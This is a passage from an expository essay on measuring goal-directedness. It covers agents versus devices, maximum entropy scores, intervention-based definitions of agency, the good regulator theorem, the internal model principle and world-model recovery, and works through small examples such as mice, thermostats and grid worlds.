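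The result matters more for someone who wants to help an agent than for someone who wants to predict it. An assistant that mistook the chess player's goal for its opposite would help the player lose, but a forecaster who made the same mistake could still predict every move, because the reversed planner paired with the reversed goal produces the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole policy and so can predict the agent perfectly.

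In practice, forecasters know only part of an agent's policy, so their predictions depend on which pair they choose. Pairs with no preference, or with a reward for doing whatever the agent does, just add an empty goal to the input-output mapping. A forecaster who extends that mapping to new conditions will predict that the old behaviour continues, while one who credits the agent with a real goal and some ability to pursue it will predict that the behaviour changes.

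More observations of the same sort may not distinguish them, just as they could not distinguish the fixed amplifier from the controller that didn't know about the pole's new motor. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and can't get these from behaviour alone. They add that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

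A forecaster can sometimes tell two systems apart just by changing the information they have. If somebody gives both pole controllers a correct measurement of the new motor, the misinformed one will lower its gain to 2.30, while the amplifier's gain will stay at 3.

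## Measuring from behaviour which description fits

Someone with a record of a system's behaviour can calculate and compare how well a goal and an input-output mapping predict it. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this or something close to it, but none is standard. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still asks mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to use in measurements.

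### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare the two kinds of description most directly. They call a system a "device" when we describe it by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when we describe it by a function it optimises. They choose between the two using Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards whichever description predicted the data better.

There are many possible devices and many possible agents, so they average over each kind. Every candidate device gives some probability to the moves on record, and the "device mixture" is the weighted average of these probabilities. They form the agent mixture in the same way. Each mixture starts with a probability of ½, so

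P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A and D are the probabilities that the agent mixture and the device mixture give to the recorded moves.

The test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route, so there are four possible goals. A device responds to its context, which is the kind of cell in front of it and the last move it made. Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 contexts, which allows 4^24 devices, or about 280 trillion. An agent picks a wrong move at some fixed rate, and the mixture averages over all possible rates. A device can also make errors, at rates that can differ between contexts.

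Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, and each is the single best move for reaching the red balloon. Averaged over all error rates, the probability of ten correct moves in a row is 1/11. Red is one of four goals, so A is at least 1/44, since the other goals can only add to this. D depends on the contexts. In a context that has never come up, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the context has come up n times and the same move always followed, the probability of that move rises to (n + 1)/(n + 4).

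| Contexts of the ten moves | A | D | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1/44 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.99996 |
| Two contexts, five times each, always with the same response | 1/44 | 1/3,136 | 0.99 |
| The same context and move every time | 1/44 | 6/1,716 | 0.87 |

The first row is an extreme case, because most cells are walls or empty floor and only eight contexts are common. The second could be a staircase-shaped corridor, where the triangle moves up whenever a wall blocks its way right, and moves right whenever a wall blocks its way up.

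One wrong move in ten would lower the red balloon's contribution from 1/44 to 1/1,320, because the error could have been any of three moves at any of ten points. The contribution also falls when more than one move serves the goal. If two moves had been equally good at every step, it would be 1/45,056. Ten identical moves would then almost certainly be attributed to a device, unless another balloon as the goal explained them better.

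Orseau and colleagues calculated scores for six trajectories. Each score is minus the natural logarithm of A or D, so a lower score means a better fit. A difference of 1 means one mixture gave the moves about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

| Trajectory | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
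| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Probably a device |

The system that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, with a probability that shrinks as the record gets longer. Without that allowance, its agent score is 92.14 and the device description fits better. The wall-follower might also have looked more like an agent if the list of goals had included "avoid walls", but it contained only balloons.

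The method gives a probability of 0.92 that the random trajectory came from a device. But assigning each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.63, which is better than either mixture. Because the method has to divide all the probability between agents and devices, it can give one of them a fairly high probability even when neither description is useful.

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

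Orseau and colleagues start from three examples of Dennett's, which we can use to test their formulas. A stone ought to count as a device, because Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. But if a stone drops straight down through ten cells of the grid and one of the balloons is at the bottom, it makes the same best move in the same context every time. This is the last row of the first table, so the formulas give a probability of 0.87 that the stone is an agent. The device mixture includes "always move down", but it also gives weight to so many other devices that its probability for continued falling rises slowly, whereas the agent mixture is divided among only four goals.

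A thermostat should be a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. Suppose it can only switch a heater on or off, its two contexts are "below 20" and "above 20", and there are four candidate target temperatures. After five cold readings and five warm ones, all with the correct response, D is 1/36 and A is about 1/44, so the probability of an agent is about 0.45, which is close to even. After 100 such readings it is 0.87, and after 1,000 it is 0.98, although the thermostat's behaviour has not changed. The probability rises because the device mixture has to estimate a separate error rate for each context and the agent mixture only one, a small disadvantage for the device mixture that grows with the number of readings.

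Orseau and colleagues accept that the AlphaGo network discussed earlier should count as an agent, even though it is entirely reactive and wouldn't adjust to a change in the rules. A high probability of being an agent therefore means that a goal summarises the record of the system's behaviour well, but it doesn't show whether the system would adjust to a change.

The stone's classification depends on the weights, and Orseau and colleagues describe a more general scheme that would correct it. The scheme covers every device that a computer program could simulate and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so a simple rule such as "always move down" starts with a large share of the weight. However, one of those programs is a planner that takes any goal and works out the best moves, so any agent can be described as a device by combining the planner with the agent's goal. The planner adds the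 same length for every agent, which limits how much better an agent description can ever score than a device description. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that also penalise long computation, which would lower the planner's weight.

### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

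To calculate it, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. An agent might pursue its goal well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything more about the agent. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, these policies have the form of McFadden's formula for commuters. The probability of each option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β says how reliably the agent picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very large β it always takes the best option. The score is

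the largest value, over all β, of the average of [log m − log(1/n)]

where m is the probability that the model gave to the choice the system made, and n is the number of options. If there are several decisions, we add up their contributions.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, which goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. We find β by trial. At β = 0 the model mouse earns 0 on average, whereas the real one earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so we raise β. The two averages match at β = log 2, or 0.69, where the model also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50. For random guessing it is −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

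| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. That seems right for prediction, because reliably avoiding cheese is as informative as reliably seeking it. If we double the value of cheese, β halves and the score stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any rescaling of the utility. They also prove that the score is zero for anything the system can't affect, and that its maximum grows with the number of decisions and options. Scores on long and short tasks are therefore not comparable.

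When the observer doesn't know the goal, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class can achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, the goal at the far end of the cliff, and wind that sometimes blows the agent upwards. The last column of the table shows the results of using a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy.

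| Policy | Score for the stated goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best possible, goal region of length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best possible, goal region of length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best possible, goal region of length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random moves 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random moves 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random moves 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

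In the first row, the search found a worse goal than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can happen because the search may get stuck, and they treat its result as a lower limit.

The score for the stated goal mostly falls as the goal region gets larger, because more policies reach a large region and success is less impressive. The search does better with large regions because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that values only those squares predicts that policy more precisely. This higher-scoring goal could mislead forecasters if somebody walled off the nearest squares. An agent with the stated goal would then plan a route to the others, but an agent with the higher-scoring goal would have no reason to go anywhere.

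When the agent moves at random 10 per cent of the time, the score for the stated goal falls to 2.4, although the agent still does the right thing at least nine times out of ten. This is probably because the model assigns much lower probabilities to serious errors than to minor ones. No value of β fits an agent that is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a slightly longer path.

The score from MacDermott and colleagues also compares the goal with guessing, when for our purposes the goal should be compared with an input-output description. A high score means that the goal predicts behaviour better than guessing, which a good input-output description usually does too. For example, the rule "go towards the smell of cheese" predicts a perfect mouse exactly as well as the goal of getting cheese does. Orseau and colleagues at least compare goals with input-output mappings.

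The score also doesn't cover new conditions, because MacDermott and colleagues say it measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that also measuring behaviour after interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

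### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, had already defined an agent in terms of interventions, as roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

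Their main example is another mouse, in the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. When the mouse tries to go one way, it slips the other way one time in four. Trying to go right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and trying to go left with a probability of 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, trying to go left becomes the better choice, because the mouse will probably slide to the right. A mouse that wants the cheese will start trying to go left once it has had time to learn about the ice, while a mouse with a fixed habit of trying to go right will keep doing so.

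Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. The two mice behaved identically before the ice changed, so a measure based on that record alone has to give them the same score. They also object that when a system makes only one two-way choice, its description is already too short for a goal to shorten. This second objection is less serious, because a long series of such choices can still provide evidence, as with the thermostat.

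The full procedure also separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it uses as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop caring how slippery the ice is, which would show that its position was only a means. A further check excludes things that respond to changes without pursuing anything. For example, a strip of paper might curl towards the side where the cheese usually lies because the smell lingers there. The strip will go on curling even if we stop the curling from having any effect, whereas the mouse has no reason to prefer either side once its moves have no effect. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under conditions that no real experiment meets exactly, including that every agent always chooses the best policy and that the experimenter can make any variable respond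 to its causes in any way.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn the cooler on when the room is cold. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on the same work, also lists heating with fixed temperature thresholds as having no adaptation. Most policies learned by reinforcement aren't agents either once training stops. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, and that training in a different setting would have produced a different policy. The system together with the process that created it therefore does count as an agent. This description can be used to predict what thermostat the designers would make next, but not to predict what the installed one will do, since it will still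 cool a cold room.

The test checks whether the system adjusts, which the claim about new conditions assumes. But it is stricter than a forecaster needs. As the open window example showed, feedback can handle some changes without a change of policy. The system must change its policy to reach the goal only when the old policy would work against that goal, as when a heater starts to cool the room.

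The test can also take a lot of work, because the experimenter has to change what the system's actions do, make sure the system can detect the change, and wait for it to learn. By then the experimenter has seen how the system behaves under that change and no longer needs to predict it. The result is useful only if a system that adapts to one change will probably adapt to others. It is plausible that a mouse that adapts to new ice would also adapt to a new arrangement of walls, but Kenton and colleagues don't test this.

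MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier procedure, also criticise it for giving a yes or no answer where a matter of degree seems more natural, and for giving an answer that depends on how the model is written. In the cheese example, the procedure finds an agent if the model has separate variables for how the mouse chooses and how the cheese is placed, but not if the model leaves them out. Those variables do represent real experiments, however, such as moving the cheese to see whether the mouse's habits change. A model without them predicts less about what the mouse would do.

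### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard begin their critique of the mouse example by removing the cheese. No route through an empty grid is better than any other, so nobody can distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues would give both a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese.

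This is awkward if the score measures how much the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence for a goal, and an empty grid provides none. To avoid misreading the zero, an observer can check whether the mouse's actions could have affected the outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares an agent's probability of reaching a goal with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. For the mouse on the original ice, the highest and lowest are 0.70 and 0.30, so a mouse that succeeds half the time could have succeeded more often. In the empty grid both are zero, so the mouse's behaviour there is no evidence of whether it wants cheese.

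The same check applies to another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, in which a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If both moves are worth the same, every policy earns the same, and random choice is the only model left in the comparison. The score is therefore zero however one draws the diagram, although Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict may depend on what one means by affecting the outcome.

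A mouse that searched every corner of the empty grid in order would be a harder case. Like the seeker of the Holy Grail, it has a goal that predicts where it will look next, but a score based on obtaining cheese would not reflect that goal. An observer could measure its behaviour against a different target, such as the number of squares it has inspected, but would have to think of that target first. A low score can also come from a lack of ability, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's abilities separately and compares its behaviour across altered grids of equal difficulty.

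Rajcic and Søgaard next object that behaviour may not distinguish between similar goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. When cheese is the only food in the grid, these goals all get the same score. This is the ambiguity of rewards again, and an experimenter can reduce it by adding bread or swapping the cheese. As Rajcic and Søgaard say, there will always be further distinctions, but a forecaster needs only those that matter in the conditions ahead. For example, if the next grid will also contain only cheese, the forecaster doesn't need to know whether the mouse would like bread.

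Their objection about a second mouse is stronger. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and each sees the other's choice while making its own. Each choice then depends on the other, and the diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use don't allow such loops. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle the loop by looking for choices that are each the best reply to the other, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Treating the second mouse as part of the surroundings, with fixed habits, avoids the problem, but the forecast will hold only until the second mouse starts to respond to the first.

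Kenton and colleagues' procedure does allow for several agents. In a learning program made of an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward each will bring, it correctly finds two agents with different goals. It fails when a person and a robot have the same goal, because it identifies them as one agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be found inside it instead of inferred from its behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realise a goal in too many ways for anyone to identify it from the weights. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't choose actions to bring anything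 about, and a different way of reading the weights might have succeeded.

They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead, without trying to define the agents' goals. This would produce useful records, but predicting what an agent will do in a situation that nobody simulated still requires extending those records with a description, either of a goal or of a mapping from inputs to outputs.

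### What the observer has to supply

All of these methods need information that the record of behaviour doesn't contain.

| Method | What the observer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Agents and devices | The system's inputs and outputs, a list of possible goals and devices with their weights, and a model of the surroundings good enough to find the best moves |
| Goal-directedness score | Which variables are decisions, which variables the goal may concern, and a way to run other policies in the same surroundings |
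| Adapting to changed effects | Which variables to include, a way to change how they affect each other, and a way for the system to learn of the change |

The choice of variables can determine the result before any behaviour is observed. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the goal may concern the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as doing whatever it does. They avoid this by considering only goals about other variables, such as positions in the grid. If the real goal concerns a variable that was left out, the score may be misleadingly low.

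Before measuring a system's behaviour, the observer has to say which part of the world is the system. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, shows that this can be hard even in a very simple world. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by one fixed rule, and a small pattern called a glider travels across them. If two gliders collide and one comes out, an observer recording one glider's behaviour has to decide whether the one that comes out is the first, the second or a new one.

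Some researchers work in the opposite direction and ask which interpretations a system permits. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) does this for systems with inputs and outputs by attributing to them states that combine something like beliefs with something like desires. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether a machine's internal states change as beliefs should. By that standard, even a machine with no outputs, which affects nothing, can be consistently interpreted as acting.

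In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues generalise from such choices. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each part depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. A person's boundary may or may not include the stick in their hand. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself must change. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and has yet to be formally proved.

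Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples require. They also mention that one could choose frames by how well they help us predict. As with Samengo's boundaries, the answer is a matter of fact once somebody has chosen a frame, and some frames are more useful than others. For the thermostat and the cooler, the right frame depends on what we want to forecast. To forecast how cold the room will be tonight, we should draw the boundary around the thermostat and use its switching rule, but to forecast what the manufacturer will sell next year, now that customers have coolers, we should include the designers and use their goal.

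## Why goal-seeking systems are more complex and less well understood

In his chapter of Klir's volume, Mesarovic describes a system that minimises a single quantity, then adds that goal-seeking is generally "of a much more complicated nature" because it involves many goals. He is comparing goal-seeking in general with his own simple example, not with terminal (input-output) descriptions. His claim is narrower than the one systems theorists often make, that goal-seeking systems are more complex than other systems and less well understood. He thought any system could be described either way, so on his view goal-seeking systems can't be a separate and more complex class.

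In the 1967 paper, Mesarovic writes that complexity has no definition and doubts that anyone can develop one on formal grounds. The only consensus he reports is that a system seems complex when limits on computing, analysis or money stop people from achieving their objectives. By that standard, a system could stop being complex if people had more computing power.

People may call a system complex because its description is long, because deriving its behaviour from that description takes a lot of work, or because it has many parts. A system can be complex in one of these ways and simple in the others. Being complex in any of these ways is different from being poorly understood. *Systems Theory Terms* remarks that it isn't very helpful to call the inside of an electron complex just because we are ignorant about it.

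### The example of physics

The poor understanding of goal-seeking systems is usually explained historically. According to Bertalanffy's *The History and Status of General Systems Theory*, modern science took from Galileo the method of breaking phenomena into elementary parts and processes. This worked very well where events could be separated into causal chains relating two or a few variables, and Bertalanffy credits it with the success of physics. A terminal description suits such a chain, with the cause as input and the effect as output. But problems with many variables remained, even for three bodies attracting one another.

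Physicists stopped explaining events by their purposes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* describes how behaviourist psychologists then tried to fit living things into a mechanical picture of the world that theoretical physicists had already abandoned. In *A Case for System-Specific Modeling*, Metcalf similarly complains that most of systems theorists' models still rely on characteristics applicable to physics.

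Biology provides some support for this history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology*, for half a century the success of experimental biology overshadowed questions about what characterises living systems. *Search for organising principles*, which Mesarovic wrote with Sreenath and Keene in 2004, argues that biologists can't predict with the numerical precision of classical physics and should look for the principles by which living systems keep functioning as conditions change.

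Imitating physics is only one possible explanation. Wolkenhauer and colleagues say that systems theory disappointed biologists in the 1960s because there was too little data to test it. They also say that cells are complex partly because they have many variables and are difficult to measure accurately. These problems would make any system hard to understand, with or without a goal, as they do with the weather. Engineers understand simple goal-seeking systems such as thermostats very well. The claim of poor understanding is more convincing for cells and companies, which are difficult for several reasons besides having goals.

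### A short goal and a long search

Noughts and crosses is small enough for us to count every position players can reach. There are 5,478, including the empty board. The game is over in 958 of them, so a table with a move for each of the rest has 4,520 entries. A computer could store those moves in about 1,800 bytes.

The goal-seeking description takes a few lines. It consists of the rules, the goal of winning or at least drawing, and an instruction to try every continuation and assume the opponent also plays as well as possible. But there are 255,168 possible games, so finding a move this way takes much more work.

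| Description | What it has to contain | Positions examined to choose the opening move |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 4,520 moves | 1 |
| Rules, goal and full search | A few lines | 549,946 |
| The same, but storing each result for reuse | A few lines, and space for 5,478 results | 5,478 |

The full search examines so many positions because it searches the same position again each time a different order of moves leads to it. A player who stores the results avoids this repetition, but by the end of the search has worked out everything in the table.

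The goal-seeking description is shorter partly because it specifies less. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so the goal doesn't determine which one the player will choose, while the input-output table lists one of them.

A terminal description can also be short. Many players follow rules such as completing a line if possible, otherwise blocking the opponent's line, and otherwise making two threats at once. About eight such rules are enough for perfect play, and they are easy to apply.

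The goal-seeking description is more useful when the game changes. If three in a row now loses, we change only one word of that description, and the search takes exactly as long as before. But the table and the eight rules are now wrong in many positions, and we have to work out new ones.

For larger problems, a full search may be impossible. Klir describes a computer designer who wants to build a circuit with eight inputs and eight outputs, all two-valued, from as few copies of a standard component as possible. The goal can be stated in one sentence, but there can be about 10^155 functions to consider. Klir cites Bremermann's estimate that a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process at most 10^93 bits, and calls the problem practically unsolvable. A cleverer method might still be able to skip most of the candidates, as with the delivery driver's routes.

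### Goals above goals

A goal-seeking system may have parts that predict results, evaluate them, choose actions and learn. It may also have goals that serve other goals. Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy* describes a thermostat that detects people and keeps the room warmer when they are there. The temperature setting serves the higher goal of keeping people comfortable without wasting fuel. Someone who assumed that the system always aimed for 20 degrees would predict the wrong temperature whenever the room was empty.

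Mesarovic developed a general theory of such systems with Macko and Takahara. In the arrangement he describes in Klir's volume, several units each control part of a process and pursue their own goals, while a coordinator above them adjusts those goals. Each unit selects its actions and the inputs from other units that would best serve its goal. The coordinator tries to set the goals so that these selected inputs match what the other units' actions will produce. Mesarovic calls this match interaction balance.

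Suppose one workshop makes frames and another turns them into chairs. Making x frames a week costs x². The second workshop earns 60y − 2y² from y frames, before paying for them. A coordinator sets a price per frame, and each workshop maximises its own profit at that price.

| Price per frame | Frames the first workshop makes | Frames the second workshop wants |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
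| 28 | 14 | 8 |

At a price of 20 the workshops are in balance, and together they make a profit of 300, the highest possible. Neither has to know the other's costs. Mesarovic proves that balance leads to the best overall result if, whenever the units are in balance, overall performance depends only on the units' own performance and never gets worse when theirs improves. The firm meets this condition because its profit is the sum of the workshops' profits, since one workshop receives what the other pays.

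Sometimes no price will make the two workshops want the same number of frames. If each extra frame is cheaper to make than the last, the first workshop may want to make either none or as many as it can, whatever the price, while the second wants about a dozen.

Adding parts can reduce the work of finding good actions. Ten units with 100 options each have 10^20 possible combinations, but at any one price each unit has to compare only its own 100 options. Mesarovic recommended hierarchies in 1967 partly because they split a large problem into smaller ones. Mesarovic and colleagues later outlined experiments to test whether interaction balance also applies to the networks that regulate a cell's genes.

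The number of parts also depends on how much detail we include. We can treat the two workshops and their coordinator as a single firm that maximises 60x − 3x², and correctly predict 10 frames without mentioning a price. The prediction will be wrong if the coordinator sets the price at 12, because the second workshop will then get only six frames. Mesarovic says that a national economy is certainly a large system, but a description of it in five differential equations hardly counts as large-scale.

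### Tables and simple wiring

A system can behave as if it had a goal without having most of these parts. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a table, which its makers have filled with every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine would seem intelligent to people who talked to it, but Block argued that the only intelligence was that of its makers.

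A table that lists a move for each noughts-and-crosses position is a small machine of this kind. It doesn't compare results or consider what the opponent might do, because whoever filled it in had already done that search. Yet we can predict its play well by assuming that it wants to win.

Nobody could build Block's machine for a long conversation, though his argument needed it only to be conceivable. Even if a person had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 10^93 possible conversations by the 31st remark, which equals the number of bits in Bremermann's limit. Any real system that converses this well has to work out its replies more efficiently.

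Simple wiring can also produce goal-like behaviour. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described vehicles with two light sensors, each connected to the motor of the wheel on the opposite side. When a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. The vehicle will approach the lamp from many directions, and turn again if somebody moves the lamp. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, cite Braitenberg's work among examples of agents that apparently need no internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in 1991, proposing that all intelligent behaviour could arise without an internal model, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recount in *General agents contain world models*.

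### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Conant and Ashby seemed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. That is the title of their paper, and people still cite it as the result. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature, though it denies that this makes the thermostat conscious.

They proved something more limited. Their regulator observes the exact state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The best regulators are those that make the outcome as predictable as possible, by giving it the lowest entropy. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem, any regulator that is as simple as possible among the best ones must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. This means that the regulator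 always takes the same action in a given state, though it may take that action in other states too.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot, and a regulator brings the room to 20 degrees by heating it in cold weather, doing nothing in mild weather and cooling it in hot weather. The outcome is always 20 degrees, so its entropy is zero. If the regulator instead tosses a coin in mild weather to decide whether to do nothing or cool the room to 15 degrees, the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

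The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce only one outcome from each state. They might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but the simplest ones don't, so their action is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby call this a model.

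An ordinary input-output table is also a model in this sense, so we can't use the theorem to tell whether a regulator predicts or searches. Richens and colleagues point out that the function could even assign the same action to every state. If a room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect, a regulator that always does nothing counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy requires only a constant outcome, so a regulator that holds the room at exactly 40 degrees does as well as one that holds it at 20.

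Conant and Ashby's assumptions are also restrictive. Their regulator would have exact information about the weather, whereas the thermostat measures only the room's temperature. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says these assumptions are highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, using a different idea of a model. At each step, their agent acts, its surroundings change, and the agent gets a sensor reading and updates its internal state. An observer decides which combinations of internal state and surroundings are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it.

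Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21, and leaves it as it is at 20. The heater and room then cycle through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

An observer can interpret the thermostat's "on" state as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and its "off" state as a belief that the room is at 20 or 21. With the heater on, a careful reasoner who held the first belief would expect the room to be at 20 or 21 a minute later, and a reading of 21 would then rule out 20. The thermostat switches off at this reading, so its interpreted belief becomes "20 or 21", which is correct but less precise than the reasoner's. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way.

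The proof assigns each internal state the belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions paired with that state in the set. Because the agent and its surroundings never leave the set, these beliefs stay true, and they change as the beliefs of a careful but forgetful reasoner would.

The theorem also holds for a doorstop, which has only one internal state. The belief attributed to it therefore never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They argue that any theorem of this type has to allow for trivial models, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to build a model first. They also stress that the model is part of an observer's interpretation, so their theorem doesn't show that a regulator has a separate part that does the predicting.

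### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. It applies to controllers that eliminate error completely.

With K = 100, the heat pump described earlier left the room about 0.1 degrees too warm, because its output K(r − c) would be zero without an error. Suppose the output instead changes at a rate proportional to the error:

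do/dt = k(r − c)

The output can now stay constant only when the error is zero, so if the loop settles under a constant disturbance, the room will be exactly on target.

If the weather warms steadily by one degree an hour, the output has to keep falling, which requires a constant error. With g and h equal to 1 and k equal to 10 per hour, the room will stay 0.1 degrees too warm. The controller can remove this error by accumulating it twice. To cancel a daily cycle completely, the controller needs a part that can oscillate with a 24-hour period.

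The idea of the proof is that when the error is zero, the controller receives no signal but must still produce an output that cancels the disturbance, so it must be able to generate the disturbance's pattern itself. The classic version assumes a linear system, a stable loop and disturbances with a known kind of pattern. It also requires the controller to eliminate the error even after small changes in the equipment, which rules out controllers that work only because their settings exactly suit one room.

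The internal model has to reproduce only the pattern of the disturbance. The improved heat pump has no record of g, so it can't predict how much its own output will warm the room. In the example with constant weather, a controller that can tolerate an error of 0.1 degrees doesn't need even this model.

For nonlinear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists conditions under which engineers can build a controller that contains an internal model and regulates reliably. These conditions show that an internal model can be enough for good regulation, but they don't show that good regulation always requires one.

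### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

These theorems concern regulators with a single goal. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue many goals, anyone who knows its policy can work out how its surroundings behave. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the present state and action.

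They assume that the surroundings have finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, and that the probabilities don't change. The agent must also have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. Its goals can have up to n steps and include alternatives. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside.

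Their proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two alternatives. Suppose we don't know that the earlier mouse on ice slips the wrong way one time in four. We ask it to try to go right 100 times from the same square, and to slide right either at most k times or more than k times. Each alternative starts with a different move, so we can tell from the mouse's first move which one it has chosen.

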